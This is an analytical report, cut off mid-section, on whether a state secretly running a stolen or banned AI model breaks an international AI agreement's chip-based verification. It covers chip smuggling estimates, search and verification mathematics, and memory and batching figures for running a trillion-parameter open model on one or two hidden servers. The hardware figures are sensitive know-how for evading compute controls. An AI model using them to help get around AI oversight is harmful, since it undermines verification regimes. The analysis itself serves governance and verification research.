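# How much a covert AI model could achieve with only a few running copies

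## The question: does a hidden AI model need much hardware to matter?

A covert AI model is one that a state trains, steals or keeps in breach of an international agreement and runs in secret. No agreement limiting how capable AI may become is in force, but researchers have proposed several, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. The proposals largely work by controlling the specialised computer chips that advanced AI depends on, so a state that wanted to cheat would need hidden chips as well as the model. The number of chips would depend on what the state wanted to do. It would need a great many copies of the model running at once to replace the staff of a ministry, but it might need only a few, on a machine that fits in a cupboard, to find one flaw in a rival's codes. If a few copies are enough to do serious harm, counting chips protects the parties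 to an agreement less well than it seems to.

### An agreement, and a state that breaks it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the setting concretely in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they want to delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and restricts research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing AI.

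Milder forms of coordination have support inside the industry. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. IFP itself recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

A declared model is one that the agreement allows and that inspectors know about. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists "deployment of only whitelisted models" as one goal a verification system could serve, and declared models are those on the whitelist. Parties may also try to continue prohibited development in secret, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance, starts with covert projects.

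### Why inspectors would count chips

A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Chips are harder to duplicate, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the reasons for building verification around them: large clusters are conspicuous, governments can withhold chips from a buyer, inspectors can count them, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors should track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and several could pool their work and act as one.

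Analysts usually measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip from 2022. Newer chips do more work, so each counts as more than one H100e, but IFP notes that the H100's generation still powers some of America's largest AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100e, so each H100e uses about as much power as a small electric heater. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

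Chips that a party reports are declared hardware, and the rest are undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that declared chips do what their owners claim and check that nobody has a large undeclared collection. No verification regime could do the second task perfectly, and the hardware it must expect to miss is its residual hidden compute.

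AI chips are already smuggled in large quantities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Those smugglers were evading US export controls, and a regime that tracked each chip from the factory would presumably lose far fewer. But a state that wants only 16 chips could still get them despite a very good tracking system.

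### The argument that inference limits cheating

AI models use computing power at two stages. Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well, which for frontier systems takes thousands of chips running for months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, and the computing power this takes is called inference compute. A state that stole its model, or secretly kept one from before the agreement, no longer needs to train one. A ban on large training runs comes too late to stop it, and a shortage of chips can limit it only at the inference stage.

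A copy is one running session of the model, working on one task. One server can host many copies at once. A use counts as few-copy if a handful of copies, running on about one or two servers, can deliver its main benefit. Mass deployment means running thousands to millions of copies in parallel.

Inference could limit cheating because a model does useful work only while it runs, and running it takes chips. A state can hide only a limited number of chips from inspectors, which limits how much work it can get from a covert model, and a violation that yields little is hardly worth the risk of discovery.

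A rough calculation suggests that a hidden model with little hardware would not matter much. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) devoted to AI. A cheat with 16 chips of similar power would have about one three-hundred-thousandth of that. If AI, like labour, contributes to national power in proportion to the hours worked, the covert model's contribution would be negligible by comparison. Baker and colleagues accordingly design their checks to cover uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but not smaller ones.

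The comparison with labour is the weak step, because ideas can be reused. An hour of work by an AI accountant helps one client once, and the next client needs another hour. But once a model has produced a proof, an algorithm or a design principle, its owner can write it down, copy it for free, give it to people and ordinary computers to use, and switch the model off. The hidden chips are needed only to find the idea, so a shortage of them would limit the covert model only if finding it took a great deal of computing, which depends on the problem.

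Pruet and colleagues give historical examples of both the hope and the catch. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography (a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key) and kept it secret for years before anyone described it in the open literature. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, is a method for breaking common forms of encryption on a quantum computer. Two decades later, researchers had made promising progress towards a machine that could run it but had not built one. Shor's idea was complete and could be copied freely, but it lacked its complementary inputs (the experiments, materials, factories, data or people that an idea needs, besides thought, before it has any effect).

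### Four payoffs that might need only a few copies

The candidates differ in what the state gets and in what it still has to do afterwards.

A covert model might supply ideas for weapons. Pruet and colleagues point out that some military secrets are facts about the physical world, so a clever enough person or machine could in principle work them out without stealing anything. For example, a model might work out a principle that a rival has kept classified for decades. The state running the model would then know the principle too, but it would still have to build a weapon that uses it.

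Research breakthroughs have wider effects. One example would be a new superconductor that works at higher temperatures. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull creates, and Pruet and colleagues discuss what a practical version of such a material would mean for navies that rely on hiding their missile submarines. The idea might be a recipe for one material, but laboratories would have to make and test it, and someone would then have to build many sensors.

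Attacks on encryption need much less from the outside world. Suppose the model finds a mathematical shortcut for breaking a cipher that a rival government uses. A state that has been storing intercepted messages could then begin to read them on ordinary computers. This payoff fits the argument about free copying best of the four, provided that the shortcut exists and does not require an exotic machine.

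Advice to leaders is an exception, because good advice about one crisis is of little use in the next. It may still need few copies, because a head of government can listen to only so many advisers. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps" in planning, moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. A leader might ask a covert model whether a rival's offer conceals one. A planner that looks further ahead than its opponent can avoid such traps and set them. But looking further ahead takes more computing, so even one copy may need a lot of hardware.

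### Who has claimed that one advance could be enough

The idea that a single AI-derived advance could upset the balance of power has prominent defenders. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the US research organisation RAND, put it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in testimony based on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The testimony was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025) first describes the problem of "wonder weapons", the possibility that AGI could suddenly produce a capability that gives its first owner a decisive lead. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could strike first and leave the enemy unable to strike back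 in kind.

Mitre doesn't say how many copies the wonder weapon would take. The only quantity in his testimony comes earlier, when he asks what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans, at the touch of a button. He doesn't say the weapon would need that many. His cyber example combines two tasks that could need very different numbers of copies. A few copies may be enough to find one unknown flaw. Disabling an entire country's means of retaliation requires finding many flaws in many systems and keeping access to all of them until the attack, which sounds more like work for many copies.

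*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two grades of "superweapon". The first would bring "subnuclear dominance", meaning its owner could subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The second, graver grade would bring a "strategic monopoly", in which nuclear deterrence itself fails. Examples include sensing that makes the oceans transparent and exposes submarines, and a missile defence good enough to block an adversary's retaliation.

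They too don't say how many copies any superweapon would require. But elsewhere in the strategy they treat numbers as important, and expect a nation's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how capable its AI is. When they describe how AI might speed up AI research, they imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human pace. On a naive count that is a million researchers, the same size as Mitre's imaginary workforce.

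In Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario, the 10,000 copies are used to create a superintelligence. They leave open how many copies of the finished system a state would need to develop a superweapon with it, so the scenario doesn't imply that superweapons require mass deployment. A state that stole the finished system would need only enough copies for the weapon work, not the 10,000 used to create the system.

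Pruet and colleagues come closest to claiming that a hidden model needs little hardware to matter. They write that advances inside a "small datacenter" may uncover what an adversary wants to protect, and may be essentially impossible for the adversary to see from outside. They do not say how small. They also list two open technical questions: whether AI will make significant discoveries in a data centre that outsiders can barely observe, and whether ten times the computing power would let a nation make discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

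The opposing view is that nations gain power by using a technology throughout their armies and economies, which takes very many copies, and that making a breakthrough first matters less. Mitre himself reads the history of military innovation this way in the second of his five problems, and Pruet and colleagues say that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than specific weapons have.

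### Ahead of what?

All of these payoffs are relative. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the observation that states seek to preserve their power relative to others. A cheating state's rivals can openly run declared models on all their declared hardware, and so can the cheating state. The covert model is therefore valuable only for what it lets the state do that rivals cannot do with declared models, or cannot do in time.

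A covert model can be far better than a declared one and still be outdone by rivals with enough hardware. Suppose the covert model's success rate per attempt, meaning the chance that one independent run finds the result, is one in a thousand for finding a flaw in some cipher, and the declared model's is one in a million. With 16 hidden chips, the cheating state makes a thousand attempts and can expect one success. Rivals with 300,000 times the hardware could make 300 million attempts, if each attempt takes the same amount of computing, and expect 300 successes. They would then know about the flaw too and could begin replacing the cipher.

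The example favors the rivals by assuming that they think to examine this cipher, devote all their chips to it, and can easily tell a real flaw from a false alarm. It also assumes that the declared model can find the flaw at all. If its success rate is zero, no amount of hardware helps, and the few covert copies have no competition. The few-copy argument is therefore strongest when the covert model can do things that declared models cannot do at all, and weakest when running more copies of a declared model can make up for its lower ability.

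An agreement could prolong this gap. Under the one that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, declared models would stay near their present level, possibly for decades. A secret one-year lead in capability, which might otherwise disappear after a year as other models caught up, could then last as long as it stayed secret. It could even last longer, because defenders are slow to adapt. Pruet and colleagues observe that organisations would have needed many years to adopt new encryption algorithms even if trustworthy ones had been available immediately.

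## Theory: what decides whether a task needs few copies or many

The flawed cipher example treated each run of the model as a lottery ticket, with some chance of solving a hard problem. Some searches for ideas work roughly this way, and for those it is easy to calculate how many runs a state needs. But a correct solution is useless to a state that can't recognise it. Some goals also require a long series of successes, and some successes are only the start of a building programme. Each of these complications changes how much a state gains from extra copies, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

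### How many attempts a search takes

Let $p$ be the success rate per attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. All of $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability $q = 1-(1-p)^n$. Rearranging gives the number of attempts it takes to reach any chosen $q$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Suppose the state wants a 90% chance of success and each attempt takes 60 hours. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the success rate for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

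| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance | Time with 8 copies | Time with 10,000 copies | Copies to finish within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 60 hours | 60 hours | 1 |
| 0.01 | 230 | about 10 weeks | 60 hours | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | about 20 years | about a week | 158 |

When success is rare, $n$ is about $2.3/p$, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts. Making a model ten times more likely to solve the problem on each attempt therefore helps as much as giving it ten times the hardware.

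Fewer copies can do the same task if they have more time. In the middle row, 10,000 copies finish in 60 hours and eight copies in about ten weeks. That delay matters in a war, but much less to a state that hopes to read a rival's messages for years, provided that nobody finds the flaw or the hidden machine in the meantime. In the bottom row, eight copies are far too few, but 158, a number between a handful and mass deployment, would finish in a year.

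A state can also use its hardware for longer attempts instead of more attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training compute, though the gains often level off after a few such increases. He points out that this suits someone who has stolen a model and wants only a few tasks done very well. But each copy then takes up more hardware, so if every task takes 100 times the computing, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

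The formula is reliable for a single problem with a known success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed records of a small language model that had tried 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on each problem hardly changed between sessions. But success rates vary widely between problems, and a state doesn't know in advance whether the rate for its own problem is high or low.

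A problem might be equally likely to be soluble, with a 30% success rate per attempt, or completely beyond the model. Putting the average success rate of 15% into the formula gives a 90% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The true chance is just under 50%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. After seven failures, the chance that the problem is soluble has dropped from 50% to about 8%. Attempts like these are correlated, meaning that one failure makes the next more likely because both may have the same cause.

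Real models show the same pattern. One small model solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time, so it would have solved 96% of the problems within ten tries if all were equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The gap was much wider in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave another small model 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems. Its average success rate on one attempt was 0.02%, so the formula would predict that it solved about 86% of the problems within 10,000 attempts, but it solved only 7.1%. A different family of models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

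Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reconciled the two patterns. On each problem, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially, as the formula implies. But every set of hard math problems they examined had a tail of extremely hard ones, which make the average failure rate fall more slowly. A limited number of attempts can't distinguish these problems from impossible ones. For example, 1,000 failures in a row are likely whether the success rate is one in 10,000 or zero.

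This is a bigger problem for a state with one fixed target than for a state with a long list of targets, because the easy ones are solved in the first few tries. Brown and colleagues found that the model that solved 61% of the mathematics problems within ten tries reached 82.9% with 100 tries and 98.4% with 10,000. The first ten tries solved more problems than the next 9,990. If a covert model can work on whichever of a hundred open questions turns out to be tractable, a few copies may achieve most of what a much larger number would.

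### Telling a right answer from a wrong one

Those percentages count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Brown and colleagues call this coverage, and they distinguish it from precision, the ability to pick the right answer from all the attempts. In their 2024 experiments, they used software tests to pick answers for programming tasks. With 250 attempts per task, a model raised its score on a set of real software faults from 15.9% to 56%, when the best system limited to one attempt scored 43%. They had no such tests for mathematics word problems, so they tried majority voting and a second model trained to score answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 brought coverage close to 100%, but the score from the best of these selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

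Later work explains the gap, although much of it reanalyses records from the same generation of small models. Bay and Yearick show that a vote among many attempts settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more attempts only strengthen its majority. In the records with 256 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45% and stopped improving after about 64 attempts.

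A good but imperfect checker also imposes a limit. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Iyengar shows that if the user simply takes one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of its being right can never exceed

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

however many attempts the model makes. Take a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model's success rate is 0.01, about half the accepted answers are right. If it is 0.0001, only one in a hundred is. A state could put every accepted answer through a slower and better check, but in the bottom row of the table it would have some 230 false leads to work through along with two or so true ones. Finding a very rare success by sheer repetition is practical only if checking is close to free and close to perfect.

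The payoffs differ in how easily the state can check the model's answers. A claimed break of a cipher is easy to check, because the state can try it on messages whose contents it already knows. A proof is nearly as easy if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. An ordinary program can then check every step, though a person must still make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. A weapon concept is much harder to check. Simulations can rule out bad ideas but are only as good as the physics in them, so the state must eventually build and test something, which takes money and may attract attention. A state might do that for five candidates but hardly for 5,000, so it needs a model that is right fairly often.

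Strategic advice offers no such check before the leader acts on it. Afterwards there is one outcome, and nobody sees what the alternative would have brought. A cautious leader might ask many copies and go with the consensus, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two answers have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

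independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations between 0.73 and 0.91 when a small model made repeated rough estimates of unknown quantities. At 0.906, thirty answers were worth about 1.1. Asking different models helped somewhat, but on the same data their errors still had a correlation of 0.59.

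AI judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5% of the items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings by a single model are worth between one and two independent ratings. Repeated evaluations can help a little. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

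The discount for correlated answers applies to averages and votes. *UpSkill* (2026) extends it to checked attempts as a rule of thumb, which it describes as crude. This can be badly misleading. Under the discount, a correlation of 0.1 would make any number of attempts worth at most ten independent ones, but a search with a reliable checker needs only one success and will eventually get it if $p$ is above zero.

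Without a way to check advice, a thousand copies may advise a leader little better than three or four. If so, a state short of hardware loses almost nothing by running only a few copies of a covert model. Its rivals can't make up for a weaker model by running more copies, as they could with the cipher. The advantage then depends almost entirely on how good a single copy is, and the state has no reliable way to find that out. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from estimating quantities and grading answers, not from statecraft.

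### Research that builds on itself

Breaking a cipher may take only one discovery, while developing a new kind of sensor may take hundreds, many of which depend on earlier ones. A state developing such a sensor succeeds by working through those discoveries faster than its rivals, rather than by making one lucky find.

Economists describe such research with an ideas production function, a formula for how fast new ideas arrive. The standard version comes from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was responding to theories in which more research effort leads to faster growth, a prediction that the record of industrialised economies did not bear out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply his model to AI research and write it as

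$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of existing ideas, $\dot{A}$ is the flow of new ones, and $L$ is research effort, which could be the number of scientists or of copies at work. The exponent on $A$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explains that past discoveries may make new ones easier, because researchers can build on them, or harder, because fewer ideas are left to find.

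The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much faster ideas arrive when more researchers work at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers get in each other's way, for instance when several unknowingly solve the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls $\lambda$ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". With $\lambda = 0.5$, running 10,000 times as many copies multiplies the flow of ideas by 100, the square root of 10,000.

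So a state with one ten-thousandth of its rival's copies, all equally able, would produce ideas at one hundredth of the rival's rate. That is far more than a comparison of chips would suggest, but still far too little to win a race, because the rival would discover in about four days what the hidden copies discover in a year. When progress depends on a long series of discoveries, mass deployment wins easily even if most of the extra copies' work is duplication, unless the covert model is so much better that the two sides' work is not comparable.

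The size of $\lambda$ is uncertain. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research effort by labour and lower in those that used population or looked only at rich countries. At 0.2, multiplying copies by 10,000 would raise the flow of ideas only about sixfold. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. For the same increase in copies, 0.4 would raise the flow of ideas about 40-fold and 0.14 less than fourfold.

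It is hard to tell from growth statistics how much extra copies would help, because crowding among researchers and the exhaustion of easy ideas have similar effects on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the long-run growth rate of technology as the growth rate of the research workforce multiplied by $\lambda/\beta$, where a lower $\lambda$ means more crowding and a higher $\beta$ means easy ideas run out faster. An economy with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ therefore grows as fast in the long run as one with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. But a sudden 10,000-fold increase in copies would at first multiply the flow of ideas by 100 in the first economy and by 10,000 in the second.

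*Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the annotated list on his website, reports that doubling computer chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. More researchers were needed because each doubling was harder than the last. Duplicated work may also have added to the increase, and the total doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Studies of software mostly estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. For programs that solve logic puzzles, the range is about 1.3 to 6.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that estimates for AI research are probably too high, because they credit research with some progress that came from rapid growth in computing power. These estimates matter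 a great deal for whether AI progress will speed up by itself, but they don't measure how much is lost by running only a few copies.

Extrapolating any value of $\lambda$ to a handful of copies is also risky. The cheat with 16 chips had about one three-hundred-thousandth of America's AI hardware. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, its flow of ideas would be about 1/550 of what all that hardware could produce, and at 0.2 it would be 1/12. The 1/12 figure is hard to believe. The estimates of $\lambda$ come from countries and industries with thousands of researchers, where an extra scientist may duplicate someone else's work. A group of eight can't cover all the specialities a large project needs.

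Copies of a model may not behave like people. They may duplicate each other's work more. In Bay and Yearick's records, the typical problem drew 256 attempts but effectively only about thirteen different answers. A coordinator could counter this by giving each copy a different approach, but coordination also takes work. According to Brooks's law, as stated in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Eight copies form 28 pairs, while 10,000 form almost 50 million. Copies that exchange messages instantly might handle this better than people do, or might only need a better division of labour. In either case, adding copies would be more useful.

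### What faster thinking leaves untouched

Even a perfect supply of ideas shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers in 1967: if part of a job can't be split among several processors, that part limits the gain from adding more of them. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of a project's time and becomes $s$ times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

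$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A ten-year weapons programme with two years of thinking and eight of experiments, construction and testing would still take slightly over eight years if the thinking became 100 times faster. With nine years of thinking and one of everything else, it would take about 13 months. Real projects fall between these extremes, and historical evidence is needed to determine where. The answer differs between weapons and codebreaking.

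By Amdahl's law, the advantage of many copies over a few depends on how much of a programme is thinking. Suppose a few copies double the speed of thinking, while mass deployment makes it almost instantaneous. A ten-year programme with two years of thinking and eight of physical work would take nine years with a few copies and eight with many. If nine of the ten years were thinking, it would take five and a half years with a few copies and one with many. Slow physical work therefore reduces the advantage of many copies, but only by making AI less useful at any scale, including to someone running a few copies covertly.

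The calculation assumes that the division between thinking and other work stays fixed, but a good idea can change it. If the eight years of experiments consist mostly of testing designs that turn out not to work, a model that picks the right design at the start saves far more than the two years of thinking. This is probably the best case for few copies in weapons research, and it depends on the model's predictions being reliable enough for engineers to skip tests. Large numbers of copies could also shorten the eight years by running suppliers, machine tools and laboratories more efficiently, but they would need equipment to run. Jones argues from his work with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

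A lack of complementary inputs can hold back research even when it needs no laboratory. AI research, for example, requires chips to test new algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck. A covert model on 16 chips might propose an excellent new training method, but its owners could test it only on a small scale. Improving the covert model is therefore a poor use of a few copies, even though the work is all software. A few copies are much better suited to breaking a cipher, if the attack runs on ordinary computers.

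### Four questions for any proposed use

1. How long would the search take on the hidden hardware? Multiply the likely number of attempts by the hours for each one, and divide by the number of copies. If nobody can guess the success rate, ask whether the state needs an answer to one particular problem or could make do with any of several.
2. How would the state know that an answer was right, and what would each check cost? Cheap and reliable checks make rare successes usable. With expensive checks the model has to be right often, and with none the quality of a single copy matters more than the number.
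3. Would one result be enough? If the use depends on a steady stream of results, compare the flow with that of rivals who have far more copies, and try several values of $\lambda$.
4. If the thinking took no time at all, how much work would remain, and could the state do it without being noticed?

Developing a high-temperature superconductor for finding submarines is a mixed case. A few copies might well come up with a promising recipe, and one good recipe could be enough. But each check means making a sample and measuring it, so the model can't work through thousands of wrong guesses, and the superconductor would still have to be manufactured. More hidden chips would help very little with the testing or manufacturing.

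## Hardware measurements: what it takes to run a few copies

The time a search takes on hidden hardware depends on how many copies of the model the hardware can run at once and how fast each copy works. Anyone can estimate both for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Both are harder to estimate for the best closed models, because their developers don't reveal the models' size.

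### How much memory a model needs

AI chips work fast only on numbers in their own memory, so the smallest practical installation is one whose chips can together hold the whole model. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up $b$ bytes. If it runs $n$ sessions, and each needs $k$ bytes of working memory, the total is

$$M = Pb + nk$$

The working memory holds what the model has computed from the session's text so far, so it grows as the session gets longer.

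Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, is a good example because it is large and its size is public. It has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives 49 billion for the preview version. Unsloth's guide to running the final release, *Mistral Large 4*, gives 52 billion, including the input and output layers. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its parameters are divided into groups called experts, and it uses only a few of these groups for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that every expert has to stay loaded because the next token may need any of them.

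At one byte per parameter, the weights should take up 1,050 GB, and the file Mistral published is 1,060 GB. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of chip memory, so the model fits, but the remaining 68 GB is very little for working memory and the software that runs the model. Digital Matters reports that the instructions for vLLM, a program for serving AI models, are to split this version across two such servers.

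Mistral also published a compressed version that stores most parameters in half a byte. The file is 610 GB, compared with 525 GB if every parameter took half a byte, partly because some layers stay at one byte per parameter. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that this version runs on four B200s, newer Nvidia chips with 180 GB of memory each. According to Franzen, training the model took about two months on 4,000 chips of the same generation.

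The table applies the formula to several installations, using 10 GB of working memory per session as an illustration. The real figure depends on the model's design and the length of the text each session is processing.

| Chips | Total memory | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s | 720 GB | mostly ½ | 610 GB | 11 |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 GB | mostly ½ | 610 GB | 83 |
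| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 1 | 1,060 GB | 6 |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | 1 | 1,060 GB | 119 |
| 8 B300s | 2,100 GB | 1 | 1,060 GB | 104 |

Going from eight H200s to sixteen allows about twenty times as many sessions, because almost all of the second server's memory is free for them. A smaller model leaves more room on the first server. Mistral states that its previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, runs on one server of eight H200s at one byte per parameter, which leaves about 450 GB for working memory.

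### Power and size

A server with eight H200s draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, according to Nvidia. Its peak speed is 32 petaFLOPS (32 quadrillion operations a second) at one-byte precision. Nvidia gives the same figure for a server with eight H100s, so one H200 server counts as 8 H100e. Two servers provide 16 H100e, the amount the cheating state had in the earlier examples. At full load, the two would draw about as much power as seven electric kettles, not counting cooling, and they would fit in a single equipment rack.

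The smallest workable installation depends on memory, but H100-equivalents measure only computing power. Eight H100s compute as fast as eight H200s but have only 640 GB of memory. They could barely hold the half-byte version of Mistral Large 4 and couldn't hold the full version.

Some people run large models on much less hardware. Unsloth has compressed Mistral Large 4 to 378 GB and to about 230 GB. By its own measurements, these versions keep 95% and 91% of the original's "top-1 accuracy", a measure based on the model's first choice for each token. Small losses in accuracy could matter more in a long chain of reasoning than in a short answer. According to *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (Spider's Web, 2026), a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a version of the model on one Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. It generated about 15 tokens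 a second.

Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* describes a machine that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model with 552 billion parameters, most of them stored at half a byte each. The V100, a data-centre chip from the late 2010s, has no circuits for arithmetic at that precision, so software has to unpack every number first. The owner still measured up to 184 tokens a second when the model was writing code. With each chip limited to 175 watts, the twelve together draw about 2.1 kilowatts.

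### Why a hundred copies can share the hardware of one

With a single session running, most of an AI server's computing power goes to waste. To write one token, Mistral Large 4 must fetch about 52 GB of active weights from memory. Each H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia, so sixteen of them could fetch the weights about 1,500 times a second at most. The calculations for 1,500 tokens would use only about half a percent of what the chips can do. (This takes half of Nvidia's headline speed, which relies on a shortcut that most models can't use.)

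Batching uses the idle capacity. The server generates the next token for many sessions at once, and each weight it fetches serves every session that needs it. In a mixture of experts, the benefit grows slowly with the number of sessions, because ten sessions may use ten different sets of experts. But the server never has to fetch more than the whole model at each step, however many sessions it runs.

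Suppose the sixteen chips run 100 copies, each with 10 GB of working memory that the chips must also read. Each step then requires reading at most about 2,060 GB, and each copy could write up to 37 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of the single copy on the Apple desktop. These are upper limits calculated from specifications, and real servers are slower because the chips also spend time exchanging results.

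Operators must trade speed for each user against total output. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA-Accelerated Mistral 3 Open Models Deliver Efficiency, Accuracy at Any Scale* presents Nvidia's comparison of output per megawatt at different speeds per user. Nvidia got its best results on a rack of 72 linked chips, so a small hidden installation would probably produce less output per watt than a large commercial one.

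Commercial services need batching to make money. Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-chip server would have to generate about 17,000 tokens a second, continuously, to match Mistral's price. This is a break-even figure, not a measured speed. It explains why few businesses would rent such a server for a handful of sessions, though a state that wants secrecy could accept the higher cost per token.

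Batching can shorten the search by running more copies on the same servers. In the earlier table of search times, eight copies needed about 20 years at a success rate of one in 10,000. If two servers can run 100 copies at the same speed per copy, the search takes about 19 months. At a success rate of 1%, the time falls from ten weeks to about eight days. A state with one or two servers can therefore run more than a handful of copies unless each copy needs an unusual amount of computing.

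### How one copy can use a whole server

Many current models need a lot of computing power. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and every token in that chain takes computing time. Some systems also run many attempts in parallel, compare them and return a single reply, so the hardware may be running a hundred sessions for one user.

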